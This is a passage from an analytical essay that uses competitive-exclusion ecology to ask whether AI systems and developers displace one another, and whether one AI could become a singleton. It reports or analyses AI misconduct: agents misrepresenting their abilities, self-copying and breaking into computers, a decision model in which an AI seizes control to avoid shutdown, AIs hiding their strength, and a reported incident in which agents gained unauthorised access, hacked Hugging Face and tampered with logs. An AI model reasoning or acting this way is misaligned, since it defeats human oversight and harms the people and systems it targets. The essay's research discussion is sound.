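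How much longer the actual lag is depends on how long each side waits before releasing a model. Suppose Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 three months before it released one, and Moonshot had Kimi K3.1 Pro one month before it published the weights. The lag would be about four months instead of 64 days. The order of the leading companies could also be different, since the company with the third-best public model might have the best private one.

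Private models could also slow the spread of knowledge. If AI systems do most of a company's research and the company keeps the results private, rivals will have fewer papers to read. Employees who leave may know less about why the newest model works, because they did not make the discoveries themselves. Outsiders also cannot query a private model, so they cannot distil it. Parallel discovery might continue for a while, but it would depend more on the quality of each company's private models, so a company with a better model could widen its lead over rivals with the same number of chips.

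The companies themselves hold most of the data that would show whether spillover is slowing. The most useful data would be the dates when each company's internal models first reached a given score on the same secret test, preferably one run by an outside evaluator. If spillover were slowing, the gaps between companies would grow, even after allowing for differences in computing power. Dated records of important research results would also help, if they showed how long each result took to appear at a rival and whether the rival had copied it or found it independently. Public rankings would show the change only later, once companies released the models.

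By December 2026 no developer had excluded the others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each led at some point during the year, and open-weight developers remained several months behind. But spillover and parallel discovery were strong throughout this period, so the record cannot show whether rivals would keep up if either became much weaker.

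## What counts as a rival when agents can be copied, edited and merged

AI companies keep replacing their models while staying in business, so anyone who asks whether AI systems displace each other has to decide whether to count companies or models.

Ecologists rarely have trouble deciding what counts as a rival. Each *Paramecium* in Gause's tubes was one individual that reproduced on its own, and its species changed too slowly to matter during the experiment. The argument's fifth premise is that the same logic holds for AI systems, which developers can copy, edit and merge. In *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, Yang and Zhai (2025) ask whether several identical reconnaissance drones with one central decision-making unit are one agent or many, which counting the drones cannot settle.

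### One replacement, four answers

Suppose a company runs a model, A, on 10,000 chips. It trains a new model, B, partly on A's outputs, then switches A off and runs B on the same chips. B might have displaced A's running copies, weights, lineage or developer. The table compares this case with one in which a rival company trains B on A's outputs, wins A's customers and buys the chips.

| What we count | The same company replaces A with B | A rival replaces A with B |
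|---|---|---|
| Running copies | All of A's copies stop | All of A's copies stop |
| Weights | In storage, ready to run again | In storage, ready to run again |
| Lineage | Continues through B | Continues in part, under the rival's control |
| Developer | Keeps its chips and customers | Loses both |

If we count running copies, B excluded A as completely as *P. aurelia* excluded *P. caudatum*, but if we count lineages, B is A's child and succeeded it. A's weights have no close parallel among animals. As long as the company keeps the file, it can bring A back, so A is more like a dormant seed than an extinct species. B's lineage is also harder to trace than an animal's, because its design may come from another company's published paper and its training data from several other models.

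*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the answer also depended on the unit. Twenty AI agents did arithmetic for pay over 25 rounds. They all ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions an agent reads before each task. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of the prompt used by one of the five most profitable agents.

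One version of the market charged agents for every token, or word fragment, that they wrote. In 8 of its 10 runs, the final population all descended from a single founder. This never happened in 10 comparison runs in which the researchers removed and copied agents at random. If lineages are distinguished by their prompts, one had eliminated 19 others, but the population's weights had not changed.

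The best unit for counting rivals depends on the question. To find out who will control chips and money, we should count developers, because they own or rent the chips and collect the money. To find out whether a trait such as deceiving users will spread, we should count lineages. If the worry is that many copies might act together against everyone else, we should count each group of copies that works towards the same ends as one rival.

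### When losers can copy winners

Unlike a *Paramecium*, which cannot adopt its rival's way of feeding, a company that is losing can adopt its rival's technology. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* gives the example of web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users to browsers such as Google's Chrome, and Microsoft issued the last version in 2022. Internet Explorer died out, but Microsoft is still in the browser business with Edge, a newer browser that uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

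Copying reduces the winner's advantage, but it can also backfire by making the competitors' niches overlap more. Suppose a company's rival is 1.25 times as fit and their niche overlap is 0.6. By Chesson's condition the company survives, because at that overlap it can withstand a fitness ratio of up to 1.67. If it then imitates the rival so closely that the ratio falls to 1.05 and the overlap rises to 0.98, the limit drops to 1.02 and the company loses. With a looser imitation and an overlap of 0.9, it would have survived.

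A losing competitor can specialise instead. Li (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, tested whether competing learning programs would divide up work without any instruction to do so. The tests covered six subjects, including cryptocurrency prices, weather and New York taxi traffic. Li sorted the conditions in each into four types, or six for traffic. For cryptocurrency they were rising, falling, sideways and volatile markets. Eight identical learners competed for 500 rounds, and Li repeated each test 30 times. A round worked like this:

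1. The program picked one of the conditions at random.
2. Each learner chose one of five forecasting methods, favouring any that had worked for it before in that condition.
3. The learner with the best score won.
4. Only the winner learned from the round. It became more likely to use the same method in that condition again, and its record shifted towards that condition.

In the main version, a learner also received a bonus in the condition where its record was strongest. Li measured specialisation on a scale from 0, for a record spread evenly over all conditions, to 1, for a record entirely in one. The learners averaged 0.747 with the bonus, which corresponds to having about 93 percent of the record in one of the four conditions and the rest divided equally among the other three. They averaged 0.329 without the bonus (about 70 percent in one condition), and learners that chose methods at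 random averaged 0.127 (about 53 percent).

Li concludes that competition alone is enough to produce specialists. The experiment does not show this, because much of the specialisation comes from the rule that only the winner learns. A learner that wins in a rising market by luck learns which method works there, while the seven losers learn nothing, so the lucky learner is more likely to win the next rising market. Li says the learners don't all converge on one strategy because the losers can't copy the winner. Removing the bonus leaves the winner-only rule in place. Li did not test gentler rules, such as letting several learners improve in each round, but expects they would weaken specialisation.

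Specialisation also requires that different methods work best in different conditions, and Li ensured this by choosing the methods. The specialised groups beat groups that used a single best method by 26.5 percent on average. But Li did not compare them with one learner that switched to the best method for each condition, which might have done just as well.

AI companies can study each other's products and train on their outputs, so Li's result applies to them only where copying is difficult. A company with private medical records might remain a specialist for years, but one whose only advantage is a clever way of prompting a model probably would not.

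### Copies, deals and mergers

Competition within a species helps protect rival species, because populations coexist when each limits itself more than it limits the other. Copies of an AI model could weaken this protection by dividing up customers instead of bidding against one another. A large population of copies would then act as one competitor, which makes exclusion more likely. Pilgrim and colleagues cite an experiment by Tian (2026) in which two AI agents began coordinating prices after another AI system gave both strategic advice.

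AI agents with identical weights can have different aims. If a buyer and a seller each use a copy of the same model to negotiate, the two copies are on opposite sides. Yang and Zhai expect most AI agents to act for people or organisations in this way. Copies may therefore compete as fiercely as their owners do, unless they share an owner, in which case a thousand of them are a single large competitor.

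Unlike species, AI systems or their owners can also make deals. Two companies might agree that one will serve hospitals and the other banks. Such deals make it less likely that one side will eliminate the other, as long as each has something to offer and can trust the other to keep the agreement.

A merger reduces the number of competitors without defeating any of them. Similarly, when ancient microbes combined to form the first complex cells, one individual came to reproduce where there had been several, although none had excluded another. Developers can merge the weights of some closely related models, and companies can buy one another. For a third competitor, a merger can be as bad as one rival excluding the other, because the third competitor then faces a single opponent with the resources of both.

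### Whether natural selection favours AIs

People choose most of an AI system's traits, which makes AI development look more like breeding than like evolution in the wild. Hendrycks argues that this makes little difference. He starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for evolution by natural selection:

- **Variation.** Individuals differ. Hendrycks expects many AI agents, because companies, armies and private users will adapt them for different purposes.
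- **Retention.** Each version resembles the one before. The agents do not have to reproduce, because developers can base a new model on an old one or simply reuse its design and data.
- **Differential fitness.** Some variants spread more than others. People will copy and imitate the agents that work best or sell best.

He argues from these conditions that the most widespread AIs will be selfish. He calls an agent selfish if it spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to, so a program that puts a clerk out of work may count. He expects companies that let AI make more decisions to beat more cautious ones. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will usually do better. An agent that is hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off. He thinks these advantages add up over many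 generations.

Hendrycks also doubts that the usual reasons animals help one another would lead AIs to help people. Animals often help those who can return the favour, but people may eventually have little to offer an AI. Animals also help their relatives, and AIs would be much more closely related to one another than to people.

He bases his claim that evolution does not require biology on the Price equation, which describes how the average amount of a trait changes from one generation to the next. It can be written as:

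W × (change in average z) = Cov(w, z) + E(w × d)

- z is how much of the trait each model has.
- w is how many successors each model leaves, and W is the average of w.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z. It is positive if models with more of the trait leave more successors, and it measures selection.
- d is the difference between a model and its successors, for example because developers edited them. E(w × d) is the average of w × d over all the models.

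Suppose one model hides its mistakes in 10 percent of tasks and another in 30 percent, and the second leaves three times as many successors. Selection alone raises the average rate from 20 to 25 percent. If developers also retrain every successor to lower its rate by 10 percentage points, the average falls to 15 percent, even though selection still favours concealment.

Lewontin's conditions therefore do not determine the direction in which a trait will change. Developers can change d by retraining models and w by choosing which models to copy.

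Boudry and Friederich's main objection in *The Selfish Machine?* rests on who decides what gets copied. They accept that AI development meets Hendrycks's three conditions, but so does dog breeding, and breeders have produced many gentle, obedient breeds by preventing aggressive dogs from reproducing. Hendrycks's conditions cover any kind of selection, but his examples of selfishness, such as lions that kill other males' cubs, come from animals that nobody bred. Boudry and Friederich add that a bred system may not be safe, since an army could breed AI to kill, as some people breed dogs to fight.

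Hendrycks replies that competition constrains developers' choices. A company that refuses to sell a ruthless agent may lose its customers to one that sells it, so competition determines which traits spread. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has also made some technologies safer. Airlines compete on safety because passengers care about it, regulators demand it and crashes are expensive. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many more uses and its makers understand it less well than engineers understand aircraft.

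Airlines and AI agents also differ in who gets hurt. A plane crash kills the airline's customers, so they have a strong reason to demand safety. When an AI agent cheats on behalf of its owner, the victim is usually someone else. Buyers' preferences may protect only the buyers, so Hendrycks's argument is strongest where the harm falls on outsiders and the law does not make the owner pay for it.

Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence for both sides. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents lost 500 for each mistake, and average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent over the 25 rounds. In another, agents paid one unit per token, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent because agents that wrote less also reasoned less. Some of their prompts came to include instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". When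 the researchers removed and copied agents at random, accuracy rose to 67 percent, though that rise could have been due to chance. The rewording of prompts therefore does not explain the fall to 10 percent.

The agents did not know how the market paid them and received no feedback, so they could not have been scheming. The outcome depended on what the market rewarded, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. But the token market also produced a harmful trait that was not written into its rules, which is the kind of result Hendrycks fears. A customer who checked the sums would soon have stopped paying, so the danger is greater when customers cannot easily check the work.

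Pilgrim and colleagues review two other experiments with equally mixed results. In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, agents played a game about giving to others, and the more successful half advised the next generation. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those built on GPT-4o. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, agents that bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions learned to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts.

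### Weak inheritance and perfect copies

Boudry and Friederich also doubt that AI systems inherit traits in the right way for natural selection to shape them. Selection is most powerful when parents pass small variations to their own offspring, but AI developers borrow from many models at once and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Hendrycks replies that any resemblance between versions is enough, and that rapid change only means that evolution is fast. The Price equation supports his claim about resemblance. But it also implies that when developers make large changes between versions, knowing which traits selection favours does little to help predict what the next model will be like.

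Selection cannot act on a population of identical copies. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which language models reproduced with inherited variation, and selection made them better at reproducing. But a model can also set its mutation rate to zero, which no organism can do, and its lineage then stops evolving. Hendrycks still expects variety to persist, because users have different needs and because identical copies share any weakness that a rival finds in one of them.

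Both sides agree about the most dangerous case, in which AI systems copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computers and money. Boudry and Friederich write that such systems would have "gone feral", and that selfish traits could then evolve as they do in wild animals. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, think this could happen soon. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and in which models broke into other computers to make copies. These experiments show that self-copying is possible, but evolution would also require the copies to vary and to pass on their differences, and Müller and colleagues do not say that this has happened.

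They also think that breeding under human control can fail. Developers judge complex systems mainly by their behaviour in tests, where a rare but catastrophic fault may never appear, and they can retrain or reject a model only for faults they have noticed. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to measure a system's ability to evolve, because the line between breeding and uncontrolled evolution is otherwise hard to enforce.

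### What AI systems need from people

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had offered only verbal arguments where biologists and economists would build a model. Lo and Zhao have since built one. In their model, natural selection can favour AI systems that help people, even when helping slows the systems' spread.

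AI systems depend on people to repair them. Systems that share the same technology may all fail together, and people may choose to restore the ones that were useful to them. Suppose a helpful lineage doubles its number of copies every year and an unhelpful one triples them. Every four years a fault destroys 99 percent of the copies in both, and people fully restore only the helpful lineage. Between faults, the ratio of unhelpful to helpful copies grows about fivefold. Each fault and restoration then cuts that ratio by a factor of 100, so in the long run the helpful lineage outnumbers the unhelpful one.

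This protection would disappear if the copies failed one at a time, because the unhelpful lineage could replace each lost copy from those still running. It would also disappear if that lineage could restore itself after a fault. Lo and Zhao add that people must correctly identify which systems have helped them, and may lose the incentive to reward those systems. People's limited resources also have less effect as the number of AI systems grows.

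AI systems currently depend heavily on people. People build the chips, run the power stations and replace broken parts, and Yang and Zhai point out that an AI agent's owner usually controls everything from its activation to its decommissioning. Ordinary competitors do not rely on each other like this. *P. aurelia* lost nothing when *P. caudatum* died out, but if people died out today, AI systems would stop running once the power failed.

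AI systems are less likely to cause human extinction while they depend on people to keep them running. This dependence gives people much less protection against losing work or control, because AI systems need only the people who maintain them, and most people do other jobs. It gives rival AI systems almost no protection, because a data centre can run without any particular model.

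## Whether one AI system could keep all rivals out

A leading AI system might lose little if all other AI systems disappeared. But to stay free of rivals, it would have to prevent anyone from building new ones.

An AI system that kept out all rivals would be a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, writes that a singleton can prevent internal and external threats to its supremacy, and that it controls the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory.

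Bostrom's examples of singletons that are not AIs include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers enforce it. He thinks intelligent life from Earth will probably form a singleton eventually, partly because human societies have grown from bands into states and international organisations.

A singleton could keep out rivals without eliminating other minds. It could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and people living under a machine singleton might hardly notice it. Billions of people and AI systems could live under a singleton as long as none could overthrow it.

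In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". The holder need not use it. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, which may have been close to a decisive strategic advantage. Yet the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building its own.

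### Taking the resources or stopping the rival

An agent can exclude a rival by outcompeting it or by interfering with it. In Gause's experiments, *P. aurelia* outcompeted *P. caudatum* by eating the bacteria that both needed. An AI system that interfered would stop others from building a rival, for example by seizing chips, sabotaging data centres or threatening war.

An AI system would struggle to exclude every rival by outcompeting them, because some can survive on a small share of the resources. Moonshot, for example, seems to have matched an older OpenAI model with far less computing power. A government might also fund an unprofitable rival to avoid depending on a foreign system. The leader would therefore need to control nearly all the world's chips or electricity, not just win most of the customers.

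The strongest arguments for a singleton rely instead on the leader interfering with its rivals. Bostrom writes that an agency with a decisive lead could use its superior technology to prevent others from catching up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how the holder of a decisive advantage could stop all other AI programmes by threats or war.

The competitive exclusion principle is about populations that use up a shared resource, so it does not support these arguments. Interference in nature, such as bacteria keeping yeast out of nectar by making it acidic, is not evidence that an AI system could stop every rival or would want to. Its ability to do so depends largely on how far ahead of its rivals it gets.

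### How a small lead can become a large one

Suppose that two AI systems have sizes 1.1 and 1.0, where size could mean research output or wealth. Each grows at a rate that depends on its own size, x:

dx/dt = k × x^p

The constant k is the same for both, and setting it to 1 only fixes the unit of time. The power p determines what happens to the lead:

- If p is below 1, the larger system grows more slowly in percentage terms, so the two converge.
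- If p is exactly 1, both grow exponentially and the leader stays 1.1 times as large.
- If p is above 1, the larger system grows faster in percentage terms, so its lead widens.

When p is 2, 1/x falls by 1 in each unit of time. The leader's 1/x starts at 0.909 and the follower's starts at 1. After 0.909 units of time, the leader's 1/x reaches zero, which means its size becomes infinite. The follower's 1/x is then 0.091, so its size is only 11.

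| Leader's size | Follower's size if p = 0.5 | If p = 1 | If p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 10.7 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 110 | 109 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,100 | 1,097 | 1,000 | 10.9 |
| Infinity | Infinity | Infinity | 11 |

No real system can grow to infinity, and a limit on size changes the result. Suppose p is 2, neither system can grow past 110, and the leader takes three years to reach that size. The leader is then 11 times as large as the follower, but the follower reaches 110 less than four months later. Here, fast growth gives the leader a few months to stop the follower by other means, but does not itself exclude the follower.

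### Whether AI research speeds itself up

For AI, the value of p depends on how much each advance speeds up the next one. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses an equation that economists use for technological progress. As Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains it:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

- A is how efficiently AI systems use computing power.
- L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is its productivity.
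- λ (lambda) is at most 1. It is lower if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) is above zero and measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises.

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, L is proportional to A, because more efficient systems can do more work on the same machines. Replacing L with A gives p = 1 + λ − β. So p is above 1 when λ/β, which researchers call the returns to research effort, is above 1.

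Ho and Whitfill estimated the ratio from past progress in three areas of AI (*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, 2025). Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). If the ratio stayed that high once AI did all the research, and nothing else held progress back, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But the uncertainty around the estimates extends below 1, and Ho and Whitfill warn that their measures of research effort and results are very imperfect.

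Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that an intelligence explosion requires AI systems to become more efficient and also able to do a growing share of research tasks. Otherwise, either the tasks left to people would limit progress, or a fixed stock of computers would be spread over more and more tasks. He estimates the returns at 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for the range of tasks, and both must exceed 1. The efficiency figure could plausibly be between 0.45 and 2.52. Both conditions held in 49 percent of his simulations, which he says is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

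AI systems do not yet do all the research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that in August 2026 AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March.

Even an intelligence explosion might not leave one developer far ahead. In Ord's equation, p is always below 2, because λ is at most 1 and β is above zero. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio of λ to β is 1.2 and p is only 1.1. A leader that starts 10 percent ahead is then 21 percent ahead after growing a thousandfold and 45 percent ahead after growing a millionfold. With a ratio of 1.9 and no duplicated work, p is about 1.47, and the leader is about five times the follower's size after growing a thousandfold. Ord points out that the equation covers gains in efficiency but not in intelligence. The lead could widen faster if AI systems improved in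 both.

Real limits also end the acceleration. Ord stresses that each round of improvement takes time, and illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If researchers are AI systems that run on computers, doubling the computers' speed halves the time to the next doubling. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so infinitely many fit into four years. But if no round can take less than a month, the acceleration ends after five doublings, and speed then doubles every month. This growth is exponential (p = 1), so the leader's relative advantage stops increasing once both developers have reached this stage. The follower can catch up later, when the leader nears the limits of its hardware, data or methods.

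Training a leading model can take three months or more, which limits how quickly AI can improve. Experiments also require computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from four AI companies to estimate whether extra researchers could make up for a shortage of it. One version of their model implied that they could, but a version that accounted for the growing size of the most advanced experiments implied the opposite.

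### Outgrowing the world without attacking it

A country might be able to dominate the world without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI could do all physical and mental work. Larger economies might then grow faster than smaller ones, as in the example with p above 1, and the largest could eventually produce more than 99 percent of the world's output.

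Trade makes this harder, because countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the countries that produce the rest could outgrow it by trading among themselves. A country or alliance would need to produce more than half of the world's output to outgrow the rest.

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* treats a different objection as more convincing: followers can copy the leader's technology. For example, American AI companies would want to sell their services to German factories, which would put the new machines in Germany. The essay concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading, so even this peaceful route depends on holding rivals back. In the comments on a forum copy of the essay, one reader replies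 that spies and leaks work at human speed, so copying would not keep up with a leader whose progress became 100 times faster.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulated competition between two economies under thousands of different assumptions. Early leads either faded or grew into extreme dominance. Dominance could arise even without AI speeding up its own research, because wide use of AI produced data for improving it or because profits paid for more hardware. In those cases the follower could delay or prevent the leader's dominance, and acting while the gap was small worked much better than acting later. The simulations assume that people keep control of their AI systems, so they do not cover an AI that takes over for itself.

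### How large a lead would be decisive

A lead in AI capability that wins customers may be far too small to defeat a state. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that any single step in capability would give its owner a decisive advantage over someone one step behind. The leader might have to be many steps ahead, for example at level 30 while its rivals were at level 15. They add that such a gap may never open if rivals can steal the leader's model and know how to use it.

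Other countries could also combine against a leader. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) disputes the view that AI progress will spread among many projects, as the Industrial Revolution did, and that coalitions of slightly weaker rivals will counterbalance whoever is in front. He argued that a leader could still break away, but in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he admits that one of his key arguments had an important flaw and offers an improved version.

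A rival with nuclear weapons would be particularly hard to dominate, because one undetected submarine could destroy several of the attacker's cities. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that to dominate such a rival, a state with superintelligent AI would have to undermine the rival's ability to retaliate, perhaps by locating every submarine and mobile launcher or by building a missile defence that let nothing through. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such attempts, even by a superintelligence.

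### Why a leader might attack, and why it might not

An agent with almost any long-term aim has some reason to stop future rivals, because a rival that overtakes it could keep it from achieving that aim. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) analyzes a similar case, in which an AI decides whether to seize control from people who might switch it off.

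The AI receives one unit of reward in each period and values each period's reward 1 percent less than the previous one's. People have a 1 percent chance of shutting it down in each period. If it cooperates, its expected reward is worth about 50 units. If it seizes control, its expected reward is worth 99 units, minus whatever it loses in the conflict, so it gains by attacking if it would lose less than about 49 units. The same calculation applies if the AI expects a rival, rather than people, to destroy it.

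Small changes can reverse the result. If the AI values each period's reward 10 percent less than the previous one's, cooperation is worth 9.2 units and control only 9, so it should not attack even if the conflict subtracts nothing from its reward. Saklakov also assumes that an attack always succeeds. If failure means destruction, the patient AI needs at least a 51 percent chance of success when the conflict subtracts nothing, and 71 percent when it subtracts 20 units.

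The model also leaves out peaceful ways of reducing the danger. For instance, a leader and its rivals might agree to inspect each other's data centres. If inspections cut the yearly risk enough, even a patient leader would do better by leaving its rivals alone.

An AI may accept risks that a government would not. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that much of what keeps people from exploiting a decisive advantage would not restrain an AI. For example, people hesitate to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI that valued the added wealth as much as what it already had would not.

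Rendall and colleagues warn that states could become quick to attack in a crisis if they feared, even wrongly, that an enemy was about to gain a decisive advantage. An AI system that still depended on power stations and chip factories would be vulnerable to such an attack, so it might have good reason to hide its strength or reassure states.

States might also agree to stop racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, an assumption based on surveys of experts. When the states are nearly level and care more about winning than about losing control of AI, both race. If they fear losing control enough, each is better off pausing, whatever the other does. In between, both may prefer a joint pause but race because neither trusts the other.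 In some cases, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. The result depends on how dangerous governments believe superintelligence to be.

The state that won such a race might not benefit from winning. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a state seeking a decisive advantage would have to rely on AI systems that would probably have their own goals. The AI, rather than the government that built it, could then become the singleton.

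An AI that cares about others might still suppress its rivals. In Saklakov's model, an AI successfully designed not to harm or disempower people has no reason to seize control from them. But it might decide that another developer's system was dangerous and stop it to protect people. Kindness towards other minds therefore makes their survival more likely, but doesn't guarantee that they can build a rival.

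### Many services instead of one agent

The engineer Eric Drexler has questioned whether advanced AI needs to be a single agent. In 2019 he described a future in which AI consists of many specialised services. One might design chips, another might test medicines, and others might develop new services. Progress could be very fast because AI would do the research, but no part of the system would need long-term aims of its own or a plan to stop rivals.

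Several companies compete to sell AI as a service, but they also build agents that pursue a goal for a day or more, because customers want whole jobs done. A single company or state could also own all the important services. Drexler's picture is therefore a good reason to doubt that rapid progress requires one all-powerful agent, but a weaker reason to expect power to stay divided.

Other agents can also be useful to a leader. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers train AI as if the rest of the world would not react to it. Other agents change their habits faster when an AI exploits those habits harder. In the paper's hypothetical example, three competing AI systems book restaurant tables in San Francisco. To secure seats for their users, they make bookings that nobody will use. The restaurants' own AI systems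 respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people cannot get a meal while tables stand empty.

A leading AI system that cannot eliminate other agents has a reason to cooperate with them. One that can has less reason, unless it needs their knowledge. Trivedi and colleagues cite an argument by Evans and others that future intelligence explosions will come from many interacting agents, not from one isolated system. If so, a leader that destroyed all the others would lose a source of discoveries. But it could keep them as subordinates, so the argument supports the survival of other minds more than the survival of rivals.

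### Rivals inside a singleton

An AI system that had defeated every outside rival would still need copies, assistants and successors to run its domain, and some of them might turn against it. Copies start with the same weights, but their aims may diverge if they keep learning from different work. The system could regularly replace them with fresh copies, but it would lose whatever the old ones had learned and not passed on.

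Agents can already act outside the tasks their owners give them. Chan and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. The company had assigned about 1,200 of its AI agents to cybersecurity tests that each was supposed to complete in isolation. The agents coordinated over an improvised message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The incident shows that an owner can lose control of a large group of agents without any outside rival. It is not evidence that copies will fight one another, because these agents were working together.

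A harder problem is that an AI system might have to build a successor more capable than itself to stay ahead of its rivals. It would then have to make sure that the successor shared its aims, as people now have to do with AI. If it failed, the successor might become a rival. A singleton, which would have no serious competitors, could avoid this danger by not building successors, but a system with close competitors would risk being overtaken if it waited.

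A group that jointly dominates the world may also split. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with one another, they can outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could outgrow the remaining 25 in the same way, and the process could continue until only two people were left. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first group. A shared ideology, binding promises or a government that can stop its members from leaving might prevent the split.

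Distance makes control harder. Delay would be a minor problem for a singleton confined to one planet, since signals cross the Earth in a fraction of a second. But signals take more than four years to reach the nearest star, so an agent there would wait more than eight years for instructions and would have to make most decisions itself. Bostrom notes that a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. Singletons could coexist only if they were too far apart to affect one another.

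Bostrom thinks a singleton might last forever if surveillance and mind control became good enough to prevent internal challenges. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) argues that rigid control from the top almost always creates pressure to overthrow it. Human history offers some support for that, but human rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials whose thoughts they could not read. An AI ruler might be able to inspect its agents' weights and records, though it would also need to understand what it found.

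The harder it is for a singleton's subjects to build a rival, the more freedom the singleton could safely allow them. If building one took thousands of advanced chips, the singleton could watch the large data centres and leave everyone else alone. But developers keep finding ways to build equally capable AI with less computing power. If an ordinary office's computers were eventually enough, the singleton would have to watch every office or stay so far ahead that nothing built there could threaten it.

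## Whether people would keep a place beside more capable AI

People would need food, land and energy whether one AI system ruled the world or thousands competed. Economists have a well-known argument that people could earn these things by working, even if AI were better than them at every job.

### Trading with someone who is better at everything

The argument relies on comparative advantage, or being better at one task relative to the other tasks one could do. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith gives the example of an investor who types faster than his secretary. The investor still hires the secretary to type because he earns far more by spending that time on deals.

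Smith applies the same reasoning to AI. Suppose an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in a one-hour appointment and a human doctor produces $200. The computing power that runs the AI doctor could instead produce $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would produce $1,000 less, so it makes sense for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient.

Every person and every AI system has a comparative advantage in something, so both can gain from trade. But we cannot tell from the theory how much each side gains, and one side's gain may be too small to live on.

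### The ceiling on wages

An employer who can use an AI system will not pay a person more than the system would cost for the same work. If one copy of the system does ten times as much work per hour as a person, the person's hourly wage for that work cannot exceed a tenth of the hourly cost of running the copy.

| Cost of one copy per hour | Highest wage per hour | Highest pay for a ten-hour day |
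|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $100 | $1,000 |
| $10 | $1 | $10 |
| 10 cents | 1 cent | 10 cents |

In Smith's example, an hour of the AI costs $2,000 because its computing power could earn that much elsewhere. The AI does five times as much work in an hour as the human doctor, so the ceiling on what she can charge for an hour is $400. Her appointment is worth $200, so the ceiling does not affect her pay. If computing power became so plentiful that an hour of the AI cost $10, she could charge no more than $2.

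Low wages would matter less if AI also made everything cheap, but growing food takes land, and AI cannot make much more land. Suppose that running one copy of an AI system for a working day costs as much as a day's food for two people, and that the copy does the work of ten. A person's daily pay could then buy at most a fifth of the food they need, whatever happens to money prices. People could feed themselves by this work only if the copy cost at least as much as a day's food for ten. Below that level, someone with savings might still take the job, so trade would continue, but nobody could live on the wage alone.

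Matthew Barnett reaches a similar conclusion from a standard model of production in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. Here, AGI means AI that can replace human workers in every task. In the model, the economy's output is:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

- Y is output and A is the level of technology.
- L is labour, including AI workers that can do a person's job.
- K is capital that investment can increase, such as factories and railways.
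- W is land, which investment cannot increase.
- The exponents a, b and c are positive and add up to 1.

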